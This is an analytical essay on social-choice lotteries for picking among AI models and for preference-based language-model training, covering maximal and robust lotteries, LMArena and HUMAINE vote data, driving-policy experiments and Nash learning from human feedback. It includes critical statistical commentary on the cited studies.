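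A lottery can also be fair before the draw and unfair after it. Saito notes in *Preference for randomization* that a lottery can make people's prospects equal without making their outcomes equal. Before the draw, English and Spanish speakers both have a guarantee of 40%. If model 1 is drawn, the guarantee is 50% for English speakers and 20% for Spanish speakers. If a company draws a new model for every question, these differences average out over time as each user's win rate against a fixed rival approaches its expected value. But if a city uses a lottery to decide where to build its only hospital, no later draw compensates the losing group.

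A company that answers questions may not need this protection against disagreement between language groups. It can see the language of a prompt before choosing a model, so it can use a separate maximal lottery for each language. In the example, it would give English speakers model 1 and draw evenly among the three models for Spanish speakers, which guarantees each group 50%. The robust lottery is for cases where one choice must serve everyone, or where the chooser cannot tell which group a user belongs to.

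## What tests on real votes found

Robust lotteries are worth using only if groups of voters disagree so much that the pooled choice serves some groups badly. Khalaf and colleagues looked for such disagreement in four datasets and measured how much a robust lottery helps. In an older experiment, Bhatia and colleagues asked people directly whether they preferred a mixture to the pooled winner.

### Prompt languages on LMArena

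The main test draws on about 136,000 votes that LMArena collected on 53 models between April 17 and July 25, 2025. Khalaf and colleagues kept the four most common prompt languages and only 23 models, because many pairs of the other models had too few votes. This left 37,109 votes on 253 pairs.

| Language | Votes | Average votes per pair |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26,172 | 103 |
| Polish | 4,842 | 19 |
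| Russian | 3,530 | 14 |
| Chinese | 2,565 | 10 |

They applied Laplace smoothing to reduce the effect of small counts. Its usual form adds one vote to each side of every pair, so a 5–0 result counts as 6–1.

The measure of disagreement is the chance that two groups, drawn at random in proportion to their votes, prefer different models in a given pair. For the five most disputed pairs, it ranges from 42% to 47%. In four of the five, English speakers prefer one model and speakers of the other three languages prefer the other.

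These figures are close to the highest possible. If a share s of a pair's votes comes from the groups on one side, the published figures equal 2s(1 − s), which is never more than 50%. For example, 54 of the 86 votes on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4 came from English speakers, which gives 47%. (The written definition requires the two groups to be different, and that would give 85%.)

The reversal rate depends only on which side is ahead, however narrow the lead. English speakers preferred o4 Mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other three groups preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this pair has a reversal rate of 42%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's lowest win rate against any rival among English speakers is 48.7%, so o4 Mini led by at most three votes out of 115. If two English speakers had switched from o4 Mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reversal rate would have been zero.

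Chance alone can also produce this pattern. If every pair of models were truly tied in every language, the English majority would oppose the other three in about one in eight pairs, or 32 of the 253.

### What each language gains and loses

With a radius of ρ = 0, the lottery always picks Gemini 2.5 Pro. With ρ = 1, it is the four-model lottery described earlier, which picks Gemini 2.5 Pro only 36.3% of the time. An earlier version of the paper by Khalaf and colleagues gives the win rate of both lotteries against the worst rival in each language:

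| Language | Maximal lottery (ρ = 0) | Robust lottery (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| Polish | 47.8% | 43.9% |
| Chinese | 33.3% | 43.9% |
| Russian | 28.6% | 43.9% |

Russian speakers gain about 15 percentage points and Chinese speakers about 11, while English speakers lose 3.5 and Polish speakers 3.9. The two groups that lose cast 84% of the votes. The average of the four win rates, weighted by votes, falls from 45.6% to 44.9%. That is a small loss in exchange for raising the lowest win rate from 28.6% to 43.9%, provided that the original 28.6% reflects a real weakness.

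This robust lottery would still be optimal if all 26,172 English votes were deleted. Its lowest win rate among English speakers is above the overall guarantee of 43.9%, so none of the English inequalities in the linear program was binding. The other 10,937 votes determined the lottery, and they are spread thinly over the 253 pairs.

The maximal lottery also differs by language. For Polish speakers, it always picks o3. For English speakers, it picks Gemini 2.5 Pro 74.8% of the time, o4 Mini 20.4% and DeepSeek R1 4.9%. For Russian speakers, it spreads its picks over seven models and picks Gemini 2.5 Pro only 2.9% of the time. A small change in the votes can change a maximal lottery a lot, so these large differences could come from small differences in the votes.

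### How much of this is noise

A group's lowest win rate is the worst of many results, and with few votes per pair, the worst result is often just bad luck. Suppose Russian speakers liked all 23 models equally and cast 14 votes on each pair. A model would then have an 87% chance of losing to at least one of its 22 rivals by 10 votes to 4 or worse, which is a win rate of 28.6% or lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks weak among Russian speakers because of a 28.6% win rate. With smoothing, the chance of a win rate this low is still 47%. That chance would be smaller for a model that really is better than most, so the weakness could be real, but these votes are poor evidence of it.

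This problem is smaller for a lottery over several models. An even lottery over four models draws on about 56 votes against most rivals instead of 14. In the same imaginary electorate, it has about a 2% chance of a win rate of 28.6% or lower. So spreading the probability would improve the measured worst case even if no group preferred any model to any other.

Khalaf and colleagues computed each lottery from 80% of the votes, tested it on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over 200 random samples. As ρ increased, the win rate of the worst-off group rose, and the win rates of the best-served groups fell modestly. The robust lottery therefore does not merely fit accidents in the training votes. But 20% of the votes is only about three per pair in Russian and two in Chinese, so the worst held-out result is even noisier, and spreading the probability helps for the same reason as before.

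Shuffling the language labels among the votes and repeating the experiment could separate the two explanations. If the robust lottery gained as much with shuffled labels, the gain would come from averaging out noise, not from serving different languages. Khalaf and colleagues do not report such a test.

The reported gap between training and held-out win rates for all voters together shrinks from about 6 percentage points at ρ = 0 to about 2 at ρ = 1. The training votes therefore predict the robust lottery's performance better, but its held-out win rate may not be higher. A maximal lottery always scores 50% on its training votes, so a gap of 6 points means about 44% on the held-out votes. The robust lottery's win rate on the full pooled data is between 44.9% and 50%. If its training score is in the same range, a gap of 2 points puts its held-out win rate between about 43% and 48%, which could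 be better or worse than 44%.

The choice of models is less stable than the gap suggests. In the random samples, o3 was among the models that gained probability as ρ increased, but the robust lottery for the full data gives it no probability. A leaderboard that published a top tier based on these votes could easily include or exclude o3 by chance.

### What the LMArena test leaves open

The robust lottery is supposed to protect against a change in the electorate, but the held-out votes come from the same weeks and the same website as the training votes. On May 27, about 40 days into the period, LMArena (2025) launched a new interface that let visitors continue a conversation after voting, with a new pair of models and the winning answer as context. About 30% of votes under the new interface came from these follow-up rounds, and including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models. Training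 on the votes before May 27 and testing on the later ones would have been a stricter test, showing whether the robust lottery performs better after a real change than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

The follow-up rounds also let one person cast many votes in a single session, 118 in the most extreme case. Unless each session's votes all fall on the same side of the 80–20 split, the held-out votes are not fully independent of the training votes.

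Prompt language is also an imperfect way to group voters, since a bilingual visitor can belong to two groups. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a description of the same data, visitors write their own prompts, and the same prompt is almost never given to more than one pair of models. English and Russian speakers therefore judged answers to different questions. If English speakers asked more about programming, for example, a reversal between the languages might reflect the task rather than a difference in taste or in how well the models write Russian. The cause matters to someone who wants to treat Russian speakers fairly, though it may not matter to a company that expects more Russian prompts of the same kind.

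Developers have since replaced all of these 2025 models with stronger ones, so this particular lottery is no longer useful as advice. The test is still informative about the method, especially about how many votes per group it needs.

### Ethnic and political groups

HUMAINE avoids one of these problems because it records who the voters are. Its maker, the company Prolific, recruits people to talk to two anonymous models and compare them. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes 23,404 paid participants in the United Kingdom and the United States, sampled by age, place, ethnicity and politics. Khalaf and colleagues used votes on 15 models and grouped them in two ways:

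| Grouping | Votes in each group | Votes per pair, smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic | White 14,266, Black 4,134, Asian 3,359, Mixed 1,392 | 13 |
| Political | Democrat 3,740, Labour 3,594, Republican 2,998, Independent 2,826 | 27 |

The pattern was the same as on LMArena. At ρ = 0, the lottery favored Gemini 2.5 Pro. As ρ rose, it spread to other models, the worst-off group did better on held-out votes, and the best-served groups did slightly worse. The lowest held-out win rate for any group was roughly 30% when voters were grouped by ethnicity and 38% when they were grouped by politics. The smallest ethnic group has only half as many votes per pair, which is enough to make its worst result look worse, so this difference doesn't show that ethnicity divides people more than politics.

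Prolific reports that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge the models. Groups could still have opposite preferences. Suppose that half of the voters prefer A to B by 55% to 45%, and the other half prefer B by the same margin. A voter's group would then explain exactly 1% of the variance in votes, which matches Prolific's figure if that figure is a share of variance. But a robust lottery would help only slightly in this case. Always picking A gives the second half a win rate of 45% against B, while tossing a coin guarantees both halves 47.5%. If typical differences between demographic groups are this small, we should suspect that gains of 10 or 15 points on demographic data come from noise.

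### Groups of tasks

Groups can also be defined by the search instead of the person. Search Arena contains about 24,000 votes from March to May 2025 on 13 models that search the web. Khalaf and colleagues grouped these votes by language and then by what the user wanted: 4,269 votes for looking up a fact, 3,931 for combining information, 2,441 for a recommendation and 2,348 for an analysis. The robust lotteries again had a smaller gap between training and held-out win rates. The task groups are a better test than the language groups because they have at least 30 votes per pair of models, while the 637 German votes average only about eight. The task groups also reflect a realistic uncertainty, since a company may not know in advance what its customers will search for.

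The groups in the Open LLM data are five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and there are no human voters. A model wins a comparison if it answers a question correctly and its rival does not. The number of comparisons per test ranges from 19,303 for CommonsenseQA to 226,540 for MMLU, so small samples are much less of a concern. Robust lotteries again reduced the gap and spread the probability over more models.

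Under this scoring, a majority cycle within one test is impossible if all models answer the same questions, because the difference between two models' wins equals the difference between their numbers of correct answers. The most accurate model therefore beats every other, and the chooser is uncertain only about which test matters. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong do not count toward the margin, so a model that correctly answers every question its rival does, plus one more, beats it by the full margin of 1. Since robust lotteries depend on the size of the margins, a trivial difference in accuracy could have a large influence on the result.

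### Mixtures of driving styles

A chooser can also keep a separate matrix for each quality that people care about. HUMAINE covers several qualities, and Prolific reports ties in 65% of the comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% for the overall winner. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, the average absolute margin on trust can be at most 0.35, so trust would seldom determine the worst case, however important it is.

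Bhatia and colleagues used separate matrices in a 2021 study of simulated self-driving cars. They programmed five driving policies. Policy A keeps right and drives slowly, B keeps left and drives as fast as possible, C is cautious, D is drawn toward obstacles and other cars, and E keeps to the center lane and overtakes when it can. Fifty people recruited online watched each pair of policies on an empty road, among cones and in traffic. They said which policy was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash, and which they would rather ride with overall.

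Policy C beat each of the other policies on overall preference, with 57% to 75% of the votes, so it was the von Neumann winner, or maximal lottery. It also won under all nine sets of weights that Bhatia and colleagues used to average the five criteria into one matrix.

They then computed two Blackwell winners, the lotteries that come closest to a target set of win rates against any rival. They had fixed both targets before collecting the data. The first set a minimum win rate for each criterion, the highest being 40% for collision risk. The second required at least 25% on every criterion, and win rates on aggressiveness and collision risk that added up to at least 90%. Neither target is the one that makes the Blackwell winner a robust lottery. The car drew a new policy from the lottery every 18 time steps, so a passenger would experience the whole mixture during a ride.

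A second group of 41 people compared the mixtures with the original policies. The table gives each mixture's overall win rate against C and the win rate we would expect from averaging the first group's answers about its parts.

| Mixture | Main parts | Expected win rate against C | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First target | E 31%, C 30%, B 15%, D 15% | 40% | 29% |
| Second target | E 65%, C 31% | 42% | 66% |

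One Blackwell winner therefore beat the von Neumann winner, and the other lost to it by a larger majority. Bhatia and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 for the winning mixture, meaning that if people were evenly divided, a result at least this favorable would occur 3% of the time. But they hypothesized that at least one of the two mixtures would beat C, so the p-value should allow for two attempts, which roughly doubles it to 0.06. The evidence that the losing mixture is worse than C is stronger than the evidence that the winning one is better.

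The second mixture's result is still far from what averaging predicts, which supports the objection that people may not judge a mixture by the average of its parts. It is also a problem for the Blackwell winner, because its calculation assumes that averaging works within each criterion. Under that assumption, about 44% of people should have found the second mixture more conservative than C, but 71% did, and 45% should have found it less aggressive, but 66% did. The two groups of participants were different people, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Apart from any such effect, the mixture won for reasons the method does not capture, and a chooser could not have known in advance which of the two targets would produce a car that people liked.

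## Training a language model against uncertain preferences

In the examples so far, the options (candidates, buildings, driving policies or finished models) existed before the choice. A developer can also play the same game while training a single language model, where the options are the possible answers to a prompt. The model gives each answer with some probability, so its distribution over answers is a lottery, and training changes the probabilities.

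### Nash learning from human feedback

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes people's judgments of pairs of answers and fits a score to every answer, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. It then trains the model to give high-scoring answers. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues recount a proof that, with enough data, these scores rank the answers exactly as Borda's rule does. RLHF can therefore miss a Condorcet winner, as Borda's rule does in Brandt's example with five voters.

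In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replaced the scores with a preference model, which predicts the chance that a random person prefers one answer to another. They then looked for the lottery with the highest win rate against its toughest rival, which is a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that the lottery is still maximal if people who are indifferent between two answers pick one at random.

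They tested the idea on a small model, Gemma 2 2B, with 2,048 simulated judgments about the colors red, green and blue. When the judgments reflected the preferences of Brandt's five voters, the model trained with RLHF nearly always named the Borda winner, and the model trained by self-play, a close relative of Nash learning, nearly always named the Condorcet winner. When the preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, the self-play model named each color about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one arbitrary color.

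Real prompts have far more than three possible answers, and a preference model is less reliable for answers unlike those it has seen. Munos and colleagues therefore penalize both players for moving away from a reference model r, usually the model before this training. Let P_ij be the chance that a person prefers answer i to answer j, which equals 1/2 + 1/2 M_ij. The payoff is

p'Pq − τ KL(p, r) + τ KL(q, r)

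where KL(p, r) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / r_i) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if p = r and grows as p moves away from r. The rival wants a low payoff, so its penalty has a plus sign.

With these penalties the game has exactly one equilibrium, but it only approximates a maximal lottery. Suppose there are two answers, people prefer the first 60% of the time, and the reference model gives both answers equal probability. The maximal lottery always picks the first answer, while the equilibrium picks it 73% of the time if τ = 0.1, 88% if τ = 0.05 and more than 99.9% if τ = 0.01.

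To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues create a rival in each round by mixing the current lottery with the reference, then raise the probability of answers that do well against it. After T rounds, the divergence between the equilibrium and the latest lottery is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Many older methods only guarantee that the average of all past lotteries approaches the equilibrium, and keeping many past versions of a language model to compute that average takes a lot of storage.

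They also trained models to summarize text and had a larger model compare the summaries. The larger model preferred the best version of Nash learning to RLHF 59.8% of the time. They caution that this doesn't prove Nash learning is better, because the two methods relied on different models of human preference.

### One budget for every pair

Nash learning treats the preference model's predictions as the true matrix. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, replace that matrix with an ambiguity set. If P̂_ij is the estimated chance that a person prefers i to j, the set contains every matrix P with

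Σ_{i<j} [P_ij ln(P_ij / P̂_ij) + (1 − P_ij) ln((1 − P_ij) / (1 − P̂_ij))] ≤ ρ

Each term is the divergence for one pair and grows with the square of the change when the change is small. The radius ρ is now a total divergence instead of a share of voters.

All pairs share one budget. With ρ = 0.2, the adversary can lower one win rate from 50% to about 20%, or three win rates from 50% to about 32% each. If each pair had its own interval instead, the adversary could push every win rate to its limit at once. With the group weights of Khalaf and colleagues, it could produce only mixtures of the groups' matrices. Under the shared budget, it can make any combination of changes that fits and can create majority cycles even if the estimates contain none.

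The budget has a weakness when the uncertainty comes from small samples. The adversary uses the same amount of the budget to change a pair whether five people or 5,000 have compared it, although five votes leave much more doubt.

The training problem is

max_p min_q min_P [p'Pq − τ KL(p, r) + τ KL(q, r)]

where P ranges over the ambiguity set. The resulting guarantee is for the penalized win rate, and the plain win rate can be lower. Suppose the reference model finds three answers equally likely and a rival always gives the same one. Its penalty is τ ln 3, or about 0.055 when τ = 0.05, so the plain win rate may be up to 5.5 percentage points below the guaranteed value.

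### Why the rival's penalty makes the problem hard

Without the rival's penalty, the problem would be only slightly harder than the linear program for groups. The worst rival could again be a single answer j. For that rival, the adversary minimizes Σ_i p_i P_ij, which is linear in the unknown probabilities, over a convex set. The solution even has a simple form. For some price γ, the adversary changes each win rate so that

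ln(P_ij / (1 − P_ij)) = ln(P̂_ij / (1 − P̂_ij)) − p_i / γ

It lowers the odds most for the answers that the model gives most often, and it sets γ so that it uses exactly the full budget. The chooser can solve one such problem for each rival and take the lowest result. That result is a concave function of p and stays concave after subtracting the penalty on the chooser's own lottery, so standard methods can maximize it.

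Ahmed and colleagues warn that the shared budget can make it hard to find the worst matrix even when the rival is fixed, but in their proof they treat this search as a convex program.

The rival's penalty does cause difficulty, because it makes the rival mix its answers. If b_j is the win rate of p against answer j, the rival's best reply gives answer j a probability proportional to r_j exp(−b_j / τ). Substituting this reply leaves the adversary with the task of choosing P to minimize

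−τ ln Σ_j r_j exp(−b_j / τ)

This expression is a soft minimum, a smooth blend of the win rates that gives the lowest ones the most weight. It is concave in P, so it can have several separate local minima on a convex set. An ordinary minimum is also concave, but the adversary can minimize the win rate against each rival separately. The soft minimum combines the win rates, so the adversary can't split the problem up this way.

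For example, suppose the model always gives answer 1, which ties with answers 2 and 3, and the reference model assigns all three the same probability. The adversary has just enough budget to lower answer 1's win rate against one of the others from 50% to 40%, or against both to about 43%. With τ = 0.02, the soft minimum is 0.422 if the adversary uses its whole budget on either answer 2 or answer 3, but 0.437 if it splits the budget. An adversary that improves its choice in small steps will end up near one of the two low points. Here they are equally low, but in general the adversary might end up near the higher one, and the chooser would then overestimate the guarantee.

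Minimizing a concave function over a convex set is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every such problem efficiently. Ahmed and colleagues do not prove that this particular problem is NP-hard. If the list of answers is short, one could avoid the question by dropping the rival's penalty.

### The game with four players

Ahmed and colleagues instead solve an easier problem, called a proxy, with four players. The model's lottery p and a price γ try to raise the payoff, while the rival's lottery q and the matrix P try to lower it:

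p'Pq − τ KL(p, r) + τ KL(q, r) + γ (D(P, P̂) − ρ)

D(P, P̂) is the sum that defines the ambiguity set. The matrix player may now exceed the budget, but incurs a penalty of γ for each unit above it. The proxy must use the same γ against every rival, whereas the original problem lets γ depend on the rival's lottery, so the proxy's value can only be lower or equal. A guarantee from the proxy is therefore valid for the original problem, apart from the truncation error described below, but it may be too pessimistic.

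The proxy is manageable if the price is high enough. The product p'Pq can bend the wrong way when q and P change together, while the two divergences bend the right way. If q changes by s and P by t (measured as the sum of absolute changes and the root of the summed squares), the divergences contribute at least τs²/2 + 2γt², and the product takes away at most st. Since

τs²/2 + 2γt² − st = (√(τ/2) s − √(2γ) t)² + (2√(τγ) − 1) st

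the total cannot be negative if τγ ≥ 1/4. The payoff is then convex in q and P together, as well as concave in p and γ together, so a minimax theorem applies.

The price therefore needs a floor γ_min of at least 1/(4τ). Raising the price to the floor lowers the value by at most ργ_min, because a player who leaves the whole budget unspent receives a credit of only γρ. The method also keeps every P_ij between a small number δ and 1 − δ, which changes the value by at most δ. The total error is at most

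ργ_min + δ

and the first term is at least ρ/(4τ). An error of 0.5 is no guarantee at all. The best penalized value is never above 0.5, since the rival can copy the model, and the reference model itself always achieves at least zero. With τ = 0.05, an error term of 0.05 requires ρ ≤ 0.01, which lets the adversary move one tied pair only from 50% to about 43%.

Ahmed and colleagues add a condition under which the first error term disappears: for every pair of lotteries p and q, the best price must be above the floor. As stated, this condition can never hold, because if q = p, the win rate is one half under every matrix and the best price is zero. A weaker condition would be enough, because only the proxy's worst rival matters.

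The four players solve the proxy by each taking a small step in every round. Each step uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which keeps the players from circling the solution. The method outputs the average over all T rounds. For a fixed δ, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but a smaller δ slows the method. Choosing δ proportional to 1/√T gives a total error of order 1/√T, plus ργ_min.

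Each round takes little compute, with time proportional to m² for m answers. But the theorem's bound on the number of rounds contains the factor e^(1/τ), which is about 485 million when τ = 0.05. At that value of τ, with three equally likely answers, the bound is on the order of 100 billion rounds to bring the proxy's error down to 0.01. The method may converge much faster, but the theorem does not show that it will.

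### Results on three-answer games

Ahmed and colleagues ran three sets of experiments and write that "None of them verifies the guarantees" of their theory. The first set used 60 artificial games with three answers each. In every game, the first answer beats the second with a win rate between 51.5% and 54%. The second beats the third, and the third beats the first, with win rates between 75% and 90%. Ordinary Nash learning relies on the narrow majority, which the adversary can reverse by changing the win rate slightly.

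A budget of only 0.144 is enough to turn a 75–25 majority into a tie, although they describe the two large majorities as untouchable. A budget of 0.2 can reverse some of the large majorities and 0.4 can reverse most of them, so the games test more than the loss of one slim lead.

These games are small enough that we can compute the best possible robust value. The table compares robust training with ordinary Nash learning when the test uses the same radius as training.

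| Radius | Gain in worst-case value | Share of the gap to the best value closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 0.031 | 96% |
| 0.4 | 0.049 | 97% |

Robust training did better in all 60 games at each of these radii. The gains were modest, at most about five percentage points of penalized win rate.

Training with too large a radius lowered the worst-case value when the test radius was small. On average, models trained with a radius of 0.4 had a lower worst-case value than models trained with ordinary Nash learning at test radii of 0.05 and 0.1, and at 0.05 they did worse in every game. Models trained with a radius of 0.2 also did worse on average at a test radius of 0.05.

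This experiment used an exact solution to the adversary's problem, which is possible with three answers. It therefore tests the robust objective, not the four-player method. The convergence theorem does not cover this experiment. Even if it did, the term ρ/(4τ) would be 0.5, 1 or 2 for the three radii at τ = 0.05.

### Results on film reviews

In the second experiment, a language model wrote eight continuations for the opening sentence of each of 8,000 film reviews. The voters were three scoring formulas, which favored detailed, concise or balanced text, and the estimated matrix was their average. For each test radius, Ahmed and colleagues then drew 600 random matrices around this average and counted how often the robust lottery had a win rate of at least 50% against the lottery from Nash learning.

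With τ = 0.01, that share was between 76.6% and 98.6% for all 25 combinations of training and test radius. The measure gives narrow and wide leads equal weight, and it is based on a sample of typical matrices rather than the worst one.

The pattern also suggests that robustness isn't the main reason for the lead. The robust lottery did best when the test matrices were closest to the estimate, and a smaller training radius was better at every test radius. A maximal lottery for the estimated matrix cannot lose to any other lottery under that matrix, so under small random changes it should be ahead about as often as behind. The baseline was behind in up to 98.6% of cases, so it was probably not close to a maximal lottery. Its penalty could explain this, or its training may have stopped too early.

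The theory does not cover this experiment either. It requires a price of at least 25 when τ = 0.01, and the experiment allowed prices as low as 0.02.

### Results on summaries

The third experiment trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. There are too many possible summaries to list, so the method uses samples. In each round, the model and a separately trained rival each write a summary, a preference model compares the two, and a small network shifts the result against the model within the budget. The rival has to be separate because the model is no longer its own strongest opponent once the matrix can change.

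Three language models that were not used in the training then compared the robust model's summaries of 1,000 posts with those from Nash learning. The table shows how often each judge preferred the robust model's summaries.

| Training radius | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

Five of the six results are above 50%, and the sixth is a statistical tie. The margin of error of about 3.2 percentage points accounts for the choice of posts but not for random variation between training runs.

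When Ahmed and colleagues used a preference model based on scores and added a second language model, the 12 results ranged from 46.2% to 76.4%. Eight were clearly above 50%, one was clearly below, and three were too close to 50% to tell. Across both sets of results, the robust model won all nine comparisons at the larger radius, but its results at the smaller radius were mixed.

These results are encouraging, but they do not measure a worst case. Each judge compares the robust model with only one rival, and nobody knows whether the judges' preferences lie inside the ambiguity set. The judges may also reward something other than robustness, such as length. Ahmed and colleagues print four pairs of summaries, and the robust model's summary is longer in all four. Four examples prove little, but comparing summaries of equal length would show whether the extra detail affects the judges' choices.

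In this task, the preference model's predictions formed a cycle in only 1.4% of 1,000 sets of three summaries. Lotteries are therefore seldom needed here to resolve a cycle, and most of their benefit would have to come from guarding against errors in the estimated preferences.

### Risk in the rival's answers

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, add a different kind of caution to Nash learning. They keep a single matrix and consider the risk from not knowing which answer the rival will give. Suppose one answer always beats half of the rival's answers and always loses to the other half, while another has a 50% chance of beating each. Both have an average win rate of 50%. Against the worst quarter of the rival's answers, the first has a win rate of zero and the second still has 50%, so a cautious player prefers the second.

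Measures of this kind also amount to a worst case over a set. Judging by the worst quarter is equivalent to letting an adversary multiply the probability of any of the rival's answers by up to four. But the adversary cannot change the preferences, so the method does not directly protect against errors in the preference matrix.

In return, the game is easier to solve. Both players judge their own prospects with the same caution, so the game remains symmetric, and Horwitz and colleagues prove that both use the same lottery at equilibrium. A developer can therefore train one model against itself, without the separate opponent that Ahmed and colleagues' method requires.

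Tests of the method used prompts that can elicit harmful answers. An answer won only if a judge preferred it to the rival's and it was safer. On the worst eighth of 100 random prompts, the best cautious model won 37.1% of comparisons and the corresponding ordinary model won 27.1%, with reported uncertainties of 9.5 and 12.3 points. On the worst quarter of prompts, averaged over four kinds of prompt, the five cautious models improved on the best ordinary one by 0.2 to 5.0 points. These tests measure performance on the worst prompts, while the training guards against the rival's worst answers to each prompt, so the results are only indirect evidence that the method works for the reason the theory gives.
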